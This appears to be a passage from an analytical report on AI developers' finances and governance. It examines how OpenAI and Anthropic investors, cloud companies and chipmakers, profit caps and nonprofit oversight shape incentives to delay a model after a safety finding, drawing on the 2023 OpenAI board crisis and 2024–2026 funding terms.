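Investors with large enough holdings usually negotiate information rights. The standard American venture capital contract gives them annual and quarterly accounts, a budget, a list of shareholders and their stakes, and the right to question managers, but it lets the company withhold trade secrets. Some investors also get a board seat, or an observer who attends meetings without voting. These rights developed to help investors track a company's finances. No known agreement obliges a developer to tell its investors the results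 of a government body's tests on its models.

Even the financial information can be confusing. In September 2026, widespread reports based on information OpenAI had shared with investors put its annualised revenue at $70 billion. Under OpenAI's own accounting method, the figure was $50 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI had produced the larger number because investors wanted to compare it with Anthropic, which counts revenue differently. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full $100, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales of this kind. Both methods are legitimate, but investors who have trouble working out a company's revenue are unlikely to know much about its unpublished safety tests.

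A company can also withdraw investors' access to information. OpenAI told investors in its October 2024 round that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took an active stake in a rival. Investors with stakes in several developers have more reason than others to want a delay, but under this policy they would be the first to lose access to information about the risk.

A shareholder can also ask to inspect certain company records under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit company is registered, if she has a proper purpose such as investigating misconduct. Since 2025 these records have generally been formal documents, including board minutes and papers given to directors. If the directors had received a test result, she might get to see it. But she would need some reason to suspect that the result existed, and the process can take months, by which time the model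 may be on sale.

### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Despite all this, OpenAI's investors once helped to overturn a decision of its board in less than five days. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair. Altman and Brockman were the other two members. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

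Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. Thrive had not yet paid, and press reports soon suggested that the purchase depended on Altman. Many employees stood to lose a great deal of money.

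Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive, Khosla Ventures and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the third chief executive in three days. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there.

On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Reuters reported that some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board, though their case was weak because the directors ran a nonprofit.

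Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, joined him. Microsoft received an observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The employees' share sale went ahead in early 2024.

The investors won even though they had no votes and no OpenAI share price to push down. They could withhold money that employees were counting on, and Microsoft could offer jobs to the whole company. The offer was believable because Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Both kinds of pressure worked through the staff, who wanted what the investors wanted. If an investor tried to stop a release, the staff might oppose her, particularly if a share sale was due. They might also support her, since many employees of the leading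 developers have signed the petition for an international slowdown.

The directors who dismissed Altman did not say that any model was dangerous. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to the company's safety practices, and Shear said much the same. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner gave a somewhat different account that May, saying that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the breakdown in trust, but investors still had no safety finding to weigh.

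Before the board had explained itself, investors restored a chief executive whom they trusted to increase the value of their shares. They might have behaved differently if the board had published evidence that a particular model could help someone build a weapon. A board that wants investors to accept a costly safety decision would be wise to explain its evidence on the day it announces the decision.

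### What OpenAI has raised since, and on what terms

In the first large funding round after the crisis, investors valued the company at about 13 times its projected revenue for the next year, although the company did not publish its financial results (Fortune, 2024).

| Date | Who sold shares | Amount | Valuation | Main condition made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change its legal form within two years |
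| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | The round could shrink to $20 billion without a change of legal form by the end of 2025 |
| October 2025 | Staff | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | None known |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion from Amazon tied to a listing or an undisclosed milestone |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | At least $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | None known |

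None of the published conditions concerns safety, but those of 2024 and 2025 show that investors can make a developer's funding depend on something other than sales. OpenAI completed its change of legal form in October 2025, two months before the deadline set in the March 2025 round. It had other reasons to reorganise, so the threat to the funding may not have been decisive, but the $20 billion at stake must have influenced the decision. An investor could write a similar condition for safety, for instance by holding back an instalment until the developer had dealt with a safety finding.

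To influence a developer, an investor would need to be hard to replace, and no investor in OpenAI was until the autumn of 2026. That September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). Demand was poor, and the company reduced its target to $20 billion. It received the first $11 billion on 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). A post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put the total at $15 billion six days later, but in December the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion.

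By then OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. A wealth adviser said none of their clients wanted to take part and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Refusing to invest is a form of exit, and here it lowered both the amount raised and the price.

Investors gave financial reasons, complaining about the valuation, how fast OpenAI spends cash and how hard its accounts are to understand. Landymore adds that AI shares had fallen generally, partly on fears of tighter regulation after the midterm elections. Worry about safety may have played some part, since the round followed the Hugging Face break-in in July and the public alarm in September, but the investors quoted did not mention it.

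OpenAI badly needs its investors' money, so they probably have more leverage now than at any time since the release of ChatGPT. But investors worried about cash may not use that leverage to ask for a delay in response to a new safety finding. A finished model held back three months for more safety work earns nothing in that time, while most of the company's costs continue.

### The postponed listing and the case for patient owners

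OpenAI's explanation for staying private has changed. In June 2026, according to Techzine, its advisers said it could list in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner for less. Altman called anything below $1 trillion a "non-starter". SpaceX had listed that month, and its shares had jumped and then tumbled.

SoftBank's shares fell 13% in a day on the news that OpenAI might wait, The Decoder reported. OpenAI has no daily share price, but people who want to bet against it can sell shares in SoftBank, one of its largest owners. Microsoft's shares were a similar proxy in 2023. They fell almost 2% on the day OpenAI dismissed Altman and closed at a record on the Monday after Microsoft offered him a job. These prices are a crude guide to investors' views of OpenAI because both companies own much else, and any pressure from them reaches OpenAI indirectly.

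By September Altman was giving safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's listing. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that this was an ill-advised moment to list "given everything happening with safety". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted that the fears were valid but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a frightening future than about present concerns. The dates support her doubt, because OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 eleven weeks earlier, on financial advice. However, *OpenAI IPO Delayed to 2027 as Company Focuses on Self-Learning AI* (2026), a short and unsourced online item, reports that Altman told staff at about that time that the company was safer in private hands while the technology was so unpredictable. It adds that employees could sell shares back at $687.69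 each, which would have made the wait easier to accept.

Whatever Altman's motives, there is a serious argument that private owners are better for safety. They have already accepted that they can't sell for years, so one poor quarter doesn't make them sell. Employees don't see each day how much a cautious decision has reduced the value of their shares. Legal experts told NPR that pressure on a listed company's share price could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* similarly argues that quarterly reporting has tended to push technology companies to put growth above all else. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

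The argument is sound for a private company with plenty of money, but OpenAI is not in that position. Early in the year it did not expect to make a profit until 2030, according to Fortune (2026). Landymore puts its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. At that rate the $11 billion it raised in November would cover about ten and a half weeks, or somewhat longer if part of the loss is not cash. Deutscher cites a July report that put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. A company in this position has to keep persuading investors to fund it, and a new model is some of the best evidence it can show them. Anthropic has the proceeds of its listing, so it can probably afford a three-month delay more easily, even though its share price would fall at once.

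Staying private also has a direct cost for OpenAI, because a listing would oblige Amazon to pay whatever remains of its $35 billion. The preliminary papers of June did not trigger that payment, which falls due only after OpenAI publishes its prospectus. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to list before the end of 2028, whatever the state of its safety work by then.

Private ownership protects managers from a falling share price, whether they hold back a dangerous model or release it against an official warning.

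## Cloud companies and chipmakers as shareholders

Some of a developer's largest shareholders supply the computing power it needs to train and run its models. A *strategic investor* is a shareholder that also does business with the developer. It is usually a cloud company, which rents out computing power, or a chipmaker.

### What each company owns and sells

| Investor | Stake | What it sells to the developer | What it resells | Its own competing models |
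|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025 | Cloud computing on Azure, including a $250 billion commitment | OpenAI's models, through Azure and Copilot | Yes, including image and speech models |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | 14.6% | Cloud computing and its own Trainium chips, for at least $110.0 billion | Claude, through its Bedrock service | Nova |
| Google, in Anthropic | 13.4% | Cloud computing and its own TPU chips, for at least $121.3 billion | Claude, through Google Cloud | Gemini |
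| Nvidia, in both | Perhaps 3.5% of OpenAI; a small share of Anthropic | Chips, mostly by way of cloud companies | Very little | Nemotron, which anyone can download |
| Broadcom, in Anthropic | Less than 0.1% | Leased computing equipment | Nothing | None |

According to OpenAI, Microsoft's stake in the company was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. Particle News described a leaked list of owners from after the March 2026 funding round that puts the stake at 26.79%, worth $228.3 billion. That percentage doesn't seem to account for the new shares sold in the round, so the list may combine old percentages with the new valuation.

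OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's biggest customers. It accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. In the following quarter alone, it accounted for $10 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Microsoft also receives 20% of OpenAI's sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Those payments continue until 2030 or until they reach an undisclosed total, under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April. Microsoft may use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032.

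Amazon and Google have similarly mixed interests in Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service offers Claude beside Amazon's own Nova models, and Google sells both Claude and Gemini. Anthropic calls the three big cloud companies "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" in its filing, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, which it expects to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips from 2027. Anthropic may use up to five gigawatts.

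Nvidia and Broadcom depend much more on their sales than on their stakes in AI developers. Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Fortune, and $30 billion to OpenAI a few months later, but nearly every developer buys its chips. Broadcom bought only about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026.

### How the money circulates

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because money that a supplier invests can come back to it as revenue. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic work like this:

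1. Amazon invests. It paid $10 billion for non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.
2. Anthropic agrees to buy computing from Amazon, spending at least $110.0 billion by April 2036.
3. Amazon delivers the computing and records the sales as revenue.
4. Anthropic uses the computing to train and sell models. Its sales grow, and new investors pay more for its shares.
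5. Amazon raises the value of its stake in its accounts and reports the increase as profit.
6. Anthropic reaches the next milestone for computing capacity, which lets it draw another $5 billion from Amazon. It can do this up to three times.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared company filings in *Adding it Up* and noted that Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic had promised to spend with it. That value depends partly on judgement. It included $146.2 billion of notes that could convert into shares, and Anthropic valued the same notes at $15.7 billion less in its own accounts on the same day. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its smaller Anthropic stake for the quarter to June.

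A supplier's sales to a developer it has invested in can still be real, but it matters how much of the developer's computing its own customers pay for. At Anthropic, that share has grown quickly. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, so investors had to cover at least half the bill. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, but $2.0 billion of its costs were non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's losses are much larger, so it still relies on investors to pay part of its suppliers' bills.

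An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, and Anthropic can pay the rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic never receives cash from these notes (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The normal interest rate is 9% a year, added to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for three years would grow to about $1.31 billion. Broadcom gets a customer for its equipment immediately, but much of the cash may arrive years later, and only if Anthropic can still pay.

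The same loop can also lower valuations. If a safety finding reduced Anthropic's valuation, Amazon would have to report a loss on its stake and might become more cautious about building data centres for Anthropic. With less computing capacity, Anthropic would have less to sell, which could lower its valuation further. A strategic investor that expects this has a reason to reassure the market about a model, whatever it thinks of the finding.

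### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing and infrastructure |
| $671.5 billion | Signed computing contracts in one independent tally, at their maximum value |
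| $895.4 billion | Leases and purchase commitments together, as of early November 2026 |

The $417 billion figure for leases comes from the first public filing, in October, as reported by Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. That filing left the overall total blank. A week later Anthropic reported a combined $895.4 billion in leases and purchase commitments, so the purchases come to very roughly $478 billion. The final prospectus rounds the total to about $900 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reaches its $671.5 billion tally by adding up individual contracts, and probably misses some of the leases.

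Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031. The company excludes this from its table of commitments because the final amount depends on how much capacity its suppliers deliver. Including it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

Anthropic can cancel some of its contracts. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI arm, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. It also counts $730.4 billion of contracts for OpenAI, most of them with no published cancellation terms.

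For a delay of a few months, the bills due soon matter far more than the total. The $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026 is less than 8% of that total and averages almost $18 billion a quarter. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

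### What a delay is worth to a supplier

A strategic investor weighs a delay as any shareholder would, and then adds the effect on its own business. It gains from a delay when:

stake × (fall in the probability of disaster × loss borne by the company) + own sales gained > stake × (cost of delay) + own sales lost

Here, "sales" means what those sales are worth to the investor after its costs. In the earlier illustration, a delay spared the developer's shareholders an expected $10 billion and cost them $40 billion. A cloud company that owned 14.7% of that developer, the share that a preliminary filing projected for Amazon, would receive $1.5 billion of the gain and bear $5.9 billion of the cost. If its own sales did not change, it would lose $4.4 billion from the delay and should prefer a release, like any other shareholder.

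A fixed contract keeps a cloud company's sales from changing much. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Sean spreads each minimum evenly over its contract and gets about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft. On that basis, the three companies would collect about $8.5 billion during a three-month delay, as long as they delivered the computing capacity.

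A developer that delays a model must still pay for the computing it has contracted to buy. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. If it could cut that spending in proportion to sales, losing $10 billion of sales would reduce its profit by about $4.2 billion. If it had to pay for the computing anyway, its profit would fall by the full $10 billion. The contracts can therefore more than double what lost sales cost the developer, which gives its other shareholders a stronger reason to oppose a delay. Engineers could recover some of the computing's value by using it to test the delayed model or train the next one.

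Some of the suppliers' income does depend on a release. If OpenAI lost $10 billion in sales, Microsoft's 20% share would be $2 billion. Microsoft would receive that money later if OpenAI still reached the limit on these payments before 2030, and would lose it otherwise. Cloud companies' fees on the Claude sales they handle would also fall for a time.

A lasting slowdown would be much worse for them. The supplier is owed minimum payments, but as Zinner points out, Anthropic may not have the money when they are due. A developer that stops growing also has no reason to sign another contract when the current one ends. The supplier's stake would lose value too. A 10% fall from the September value of Amazon's Anthropic holdings would cost Amazon $23.9 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments.

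OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 89% of the $1.57 trillion of computing contracts that AIStockWire tracks. A supplier that lost one of them could not easily find another customer of that size. Suppliers therefore have reason to worry that a first delay, even if it is short and costs little, will make later and longer delays more likely. If regulators and customers came to expect a pause after every official risk finding, suppliers might have to plan for slower growth.

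### When a competitor waits

Strategic investors can also gain from a delay. In the illustration, Google's 13.4% share of the developer's net loss would be $4.0 billion, but Google would gain overall if its own models captured more than about 13% of the $30 billion lead. One of Anthropic's largest shareholders could therefore be better off if Anthropic delayed a Claude model in response to a safety finding.

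Microsoft's stake in OpenAI puts it in the same position towards Anthropic. If Microsoft owned 23% of OpenAI, it would gain $6.9 billion if the whole $30 billion lead moved there from Anthropic, and lose the same amount if OpenAI waited and Anthropic took the lead. Amazon is less protected. It got less than 2% of OpenAI for its first $15 billion, so it would recover only about half a billion dollars even if all of Anthropic's lost lead went to OpenAI, though it might also sell OpenAI more computing.

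These incentives make a strategic investor's advice hard to interpret. Google might urge Anthropic to hold back a model because it believed the safety finding, or because Gemini would sell better in the meantime. Anthropic's managers would have reason to distrust the advice either way.

### Why the stakes carry few votes

Amazon and Google hold their stakes in Anthropic as Class N shares, which carry no general votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the holders are mainly strategic business partners and that the shares usually become ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. A partner therefore gives up its votes without making its shares much harder to sell.

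Competition law is one reason for cloud companies and chipmakers to accept non-voting shares. In the United States, a company generally has to notify the authorities before it buys voting shares above a certain value, but not before it buys non-voting ones. Newsquawk notes that holding non-voting shares has historically kept such investments out of formal merger review, although competition authorities have still taken an interest in them.

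Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined three of these partnerships. British merger law can apply when one company gains "material influence" over another, which is a lower standard than control.

- **Amazon and Anthropic:** In September 2024, the authority found that the partnership did not qualify for review, because Anthropic's British sales were too small and the two companies' combined market share did not meet the alternative test.
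- **Google and Anthropic:** In November 2024, it found that Google had not gained material influence.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI:** In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved from there to control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

The US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on the same three partnerships in January 2025. It found that the cloud companies received large financial stakes and some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The staff were concerned that these terms could make it harder for developers to change supplier and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information that others lacked. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

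A right to delay a dangerous model looks to a competition authority much like a right to hold back a rival's product. If Google could stop Anthropic from releasing a model that a testing body had found dangerous, it could probably also stop one that threatened Gemini. Lawyers could try to limit the right to cases where an official body had found a danger, but Google and Anthropic would still have to agree on when the danger had been dealt with. An investor that wants to avoid a merger investigation therefore has good reason not to ask for the right.

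The contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps probably exist for the investors' benefit. Amazon's final stake is above 12%, so it may have waived its cap, unless the contract measures ownership differently. British guidance allows the competition authority to examine shareholdings of 15% or more for material influence, so Google's cap may have been chosen with such thresholds in mind.

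Accounting rules also make votes less attractive. An investor with significant influence over a company usually has to record its share of that company's losses, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI. Amazon can instead report a profit when Anthropic's valuation rises. And developers have reasons to refuse votes to companies that compete with them.

These investors still have influence through their contracts. Google bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November and has up to another $10 billion available for the company, but it can defer funding linked to Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. The exact revenue targets are secret, and Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Anthropic has usually beaten the targets, so a short delay in releasing a model might make no difference. A long delay could put the money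 at risk, and no published term offers more money for waiting until a model is safe.

### Could a cloud company refuse to offer a model?

The best reason to expect caution from cloud companies is that they can act without a shareholder vote. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $14.6 billion, came through their online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all declined to offer a new Claude model until Anthropic had responded to an official finding, Anthropic would have to reach those customers another way.

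Cloud companies might have good commercial reasons to support a delay. Hospitals and banks buy models through a cloud company partly because they trust that company, and they would blame it if a model it recommended damaged their systems. Victims would also have reason to sue a cloud company, since it can pay much larger damages than most developers. In the illustration, a delay left the cloud company with a 14.7% stake $4.4 billion worse off. If the disaster would also cost its own business more than $440 billion through lawsuits and lost customers, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save it more than $4.4 billion on average, enough for it to support the delay. That is a very large loss, but a smaller one would be enough if the company also sold a competing model.

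If only one cloud company refused to offer a model, the effect would be much smaller. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through all three big clouds, so customers could go elsewhere, and the company that refused would lose business to its competitors. Like the developers, each cloud company would find it easier to wait if the others did too. An agreement among them to refuse a model could raise questions under competition law.

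Microsoft may have a stronger position with OpenAI. The April 2026 terms require OpenAI's products to appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this exception would not apply if Microsoft could host a model but refused, so OpenAI could not release the model elsewhere first. The companies probably did not intend to let Microsoft block releases over safety concerns, and the full contract may rule this out. OpenAI would have a strong reason to contest that reading in court.

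Cutting off a developer's computing would be more drastic than refusing to resell its model, because it could stop the developer from serving any customer. It would also probably break the supply contract. Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. A cloud company that withheld computing because of an official finding could therefore lose tens of billions of dollars in guaranteed sales, since the finding would not legally excuse the breach.

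In the clearest known case of a cloud company holding back a model over safety, the company had no known stake in the developer. Microsoft had planned to offer xAI's Grok 4 on Azure in the summer of 2025. That July, xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The Verge reported in August that Microsoft's safety testers had found serious problems with Grok 4 and that the company was letting only a few customers try it. Microsoft made the model widely available at the end of September, with extra safety filters, almost twelve weeks after xAI had released it. xAI sold Grok 4 throughout this period, so Microsoft protected its own customers but did not delay the model's release.

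In an earlier episode, by contrast, OpenAI's shareholder Microsoft may have moved faster than the two companies' safety process allowed. They had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed his account. No cloud company is known to have refused to offer a model from a developer it partly owned because of an official risk finding. However, few such findings have been public, and a private refusal might never become known.

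### Why chipmakers have more to fear from a slowdown

Cloud companies earn rent on the computing that developers use, while chipmakers earn most of their money when developers add more. Suppose a developer rents ten gigawatts of computing this year and plans to rent fifteen next year. The chipmaker expects to sell chips for the extra five. If the developer grows to only twelve and a half gigawatts, the cloud company's rent is 17% lower than planned, but the chipmaker's sales for expansion fall by half. If the developer does not grow, the cloud company still collects the same rent as this year, but the chipmaker sells only replacements.

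The suppliers also differ in how much they depend on Anthropic's business. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the yearly value of Anthropic's supply contracts was equal to 1.5% of total revenue at Amazon, 2.1% at Microsoft and 4.1% at Google's parent, Alphabet, but 39% at Broadcom. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Broadcom about $100 million on the shares it bought in November. Losing a tenth of Anthropic's business would cost it far more in sales, so Broadcom has little reason to judge a delay as a shareholder would.

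Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the most outspoken opponent of slowing AI development among the large strategic investors. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei said about AI, and argued that developers would make it safer by working in the open. In January 2026 he complained on a podcast that talk of doom was discouraging investment that could make AI safer, and suggested that AI companies calling for regulation had a conflict of interest. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control.

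Huang may well believe what he says, but Nvidia also has an unusually direct interest in it. The company would lose a great deal if the whole industry slowed down, but little if one developer waited, because it could sell the same scarce chips to another. Nvidia still bought more Anthropic shares in November 2026, after September's warnings.

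## Profit caps, nonprofit control and public benefit law

In 2019 OpenAI tried to weaken its investors' interest in speed with a *profit cap*, a limit on the total return an investor may receive. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit but now expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it created a for-profit arm in which returns above the cap would go to a nonprofit.

OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In an example from TechCrunch, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to be worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. According to Fortune (2019), the first round included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested later, on terms that OpenAI did not fully disclose.

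Later investors negotiated their own limits. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that Altman described the cap as "single digits now" in 2021. It also cites press reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

Other rules supported the cap. Investors signed papers stating prominently at the top that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Directors who held a stake could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The charter, a short statement of principles, makes the unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and help it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously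 and comes close to building AGI first.

### What a cap does to the wish for speed

An investor whose stake is worth less than her profit cap gains from every extra dollar of value, just as she would without a cap. Above the cap, extra dollars go to the nonprofit. A faster release then earns her nothing more, but she could still lose her whole stake in a disaster, so her interests are closer to those of a lender who wants only to be repaid.

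In the earlier illustration, a developer was worth $1,000 billion, and a delay spared its shareholders an expected loss of $10 billion but cost them $40 billion. Suppose investors receive all of the company's value up to a combined limit, and a nonprofit receives the rest.

| Investors' combined limit ($ billion) | Their gain from delay | Their cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 2,000 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
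| 980 | 9.8 | 20 | −10.2 |
| 500 | 5 | 0 | +5 |

A cap of $2 trillion changes nothing. If the cap is $500 billion, the company could lose $40 billion of value and still pay investors in full, so they prefer the delay. Their preference switches at a cap of about $970 billion.

With the cap at $500 billion, the nonprofit bears the entire $40 billion loss and receives only half of the $10 billion gain. The cap moves the financial motive for speed from the investors to the nonprofit, which at OpenAI also controlled the company. The arrangement therefore depended on the nonprofit's directors caring more about the mission than about the nonprofit's income.

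A cap can also matter before a company reaches it, because a valuation is an average over possible futures. Suppose investors value the developer at $1,000 billion because it has a one-in-four chance of being worth $4,000 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. A cap of $2,000 billion halves what they receive if it succeeds, so their stake is worth $500 billion. If a delay would make the eventual success 4% smaller, they lose nothing, because $3,840 billion is still above the cap. But if a delay would cut the chance of success from 25% to 24%, they lose $20 billion, which is 4% of their stake, the same proportion they would lose without a cap. So a cap weakens investors' incentive to make a success bigger, but does little to weaken their incentive to make it more likely. Investors who expect only one or two companies to survive the race would still want the developer to move fast.

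Few of OpenAI's recent investors are likely to have been near their profit limits when the company abolished the cap. At the $500 billion valuation of October 2025, an investor with a 100-fold limit would have reached it only by buying when OpenAI was worth $5 billion or less, and one with a ninefold limit only by buying at about $56 billion or less. The true thresholds are lower, because OpenAI had issued new shares in the meantime. Investors who bought in early 2024, at a valuation of $86 billion, had made less than six times their money. The cap may have begun to restrain the earliest backers, but the investors providing most of the money still stood to gain from growth.

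### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit would hold shares but would no longer oversee the business. After objections from Elon Musk and others, it announced in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control but remove the profit cap. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI said the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025.

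There is some logic in this, since a 100-fold cap redistributes only enormous profits, which a company with strong competitors is less likely to earn. But a cap that rarely applied would also have cost investors little, so competition alone does not explain why they wanted it removed. The $20 billion of funding that depended on a change of legal form explains this more directly.

Every shareholder now owns ordinary shares with no limit on their value. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a 26% stake and a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation now gains alongside investors from the first dollar, whereas under the cap its largest gains would have come after investors had reached their limits. If it owned 26% of the developer in the illustration, a delay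 that cost shareholders $30 billion would cost it $7.8 billion. The Foundation, which controls OpenAI, therefore has the same financial reason to want speed as any other shareholder, and only its legal duties give it a reason to accept delay.

### What the attorneys general required

Two state attorneys general influenced those duties. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits registered there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Each agreed not to object to the reorganisation in return for commitments set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

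The most important commitment requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. On any other subject, they may weigh profit in the normal way.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives whatever its directors receive.

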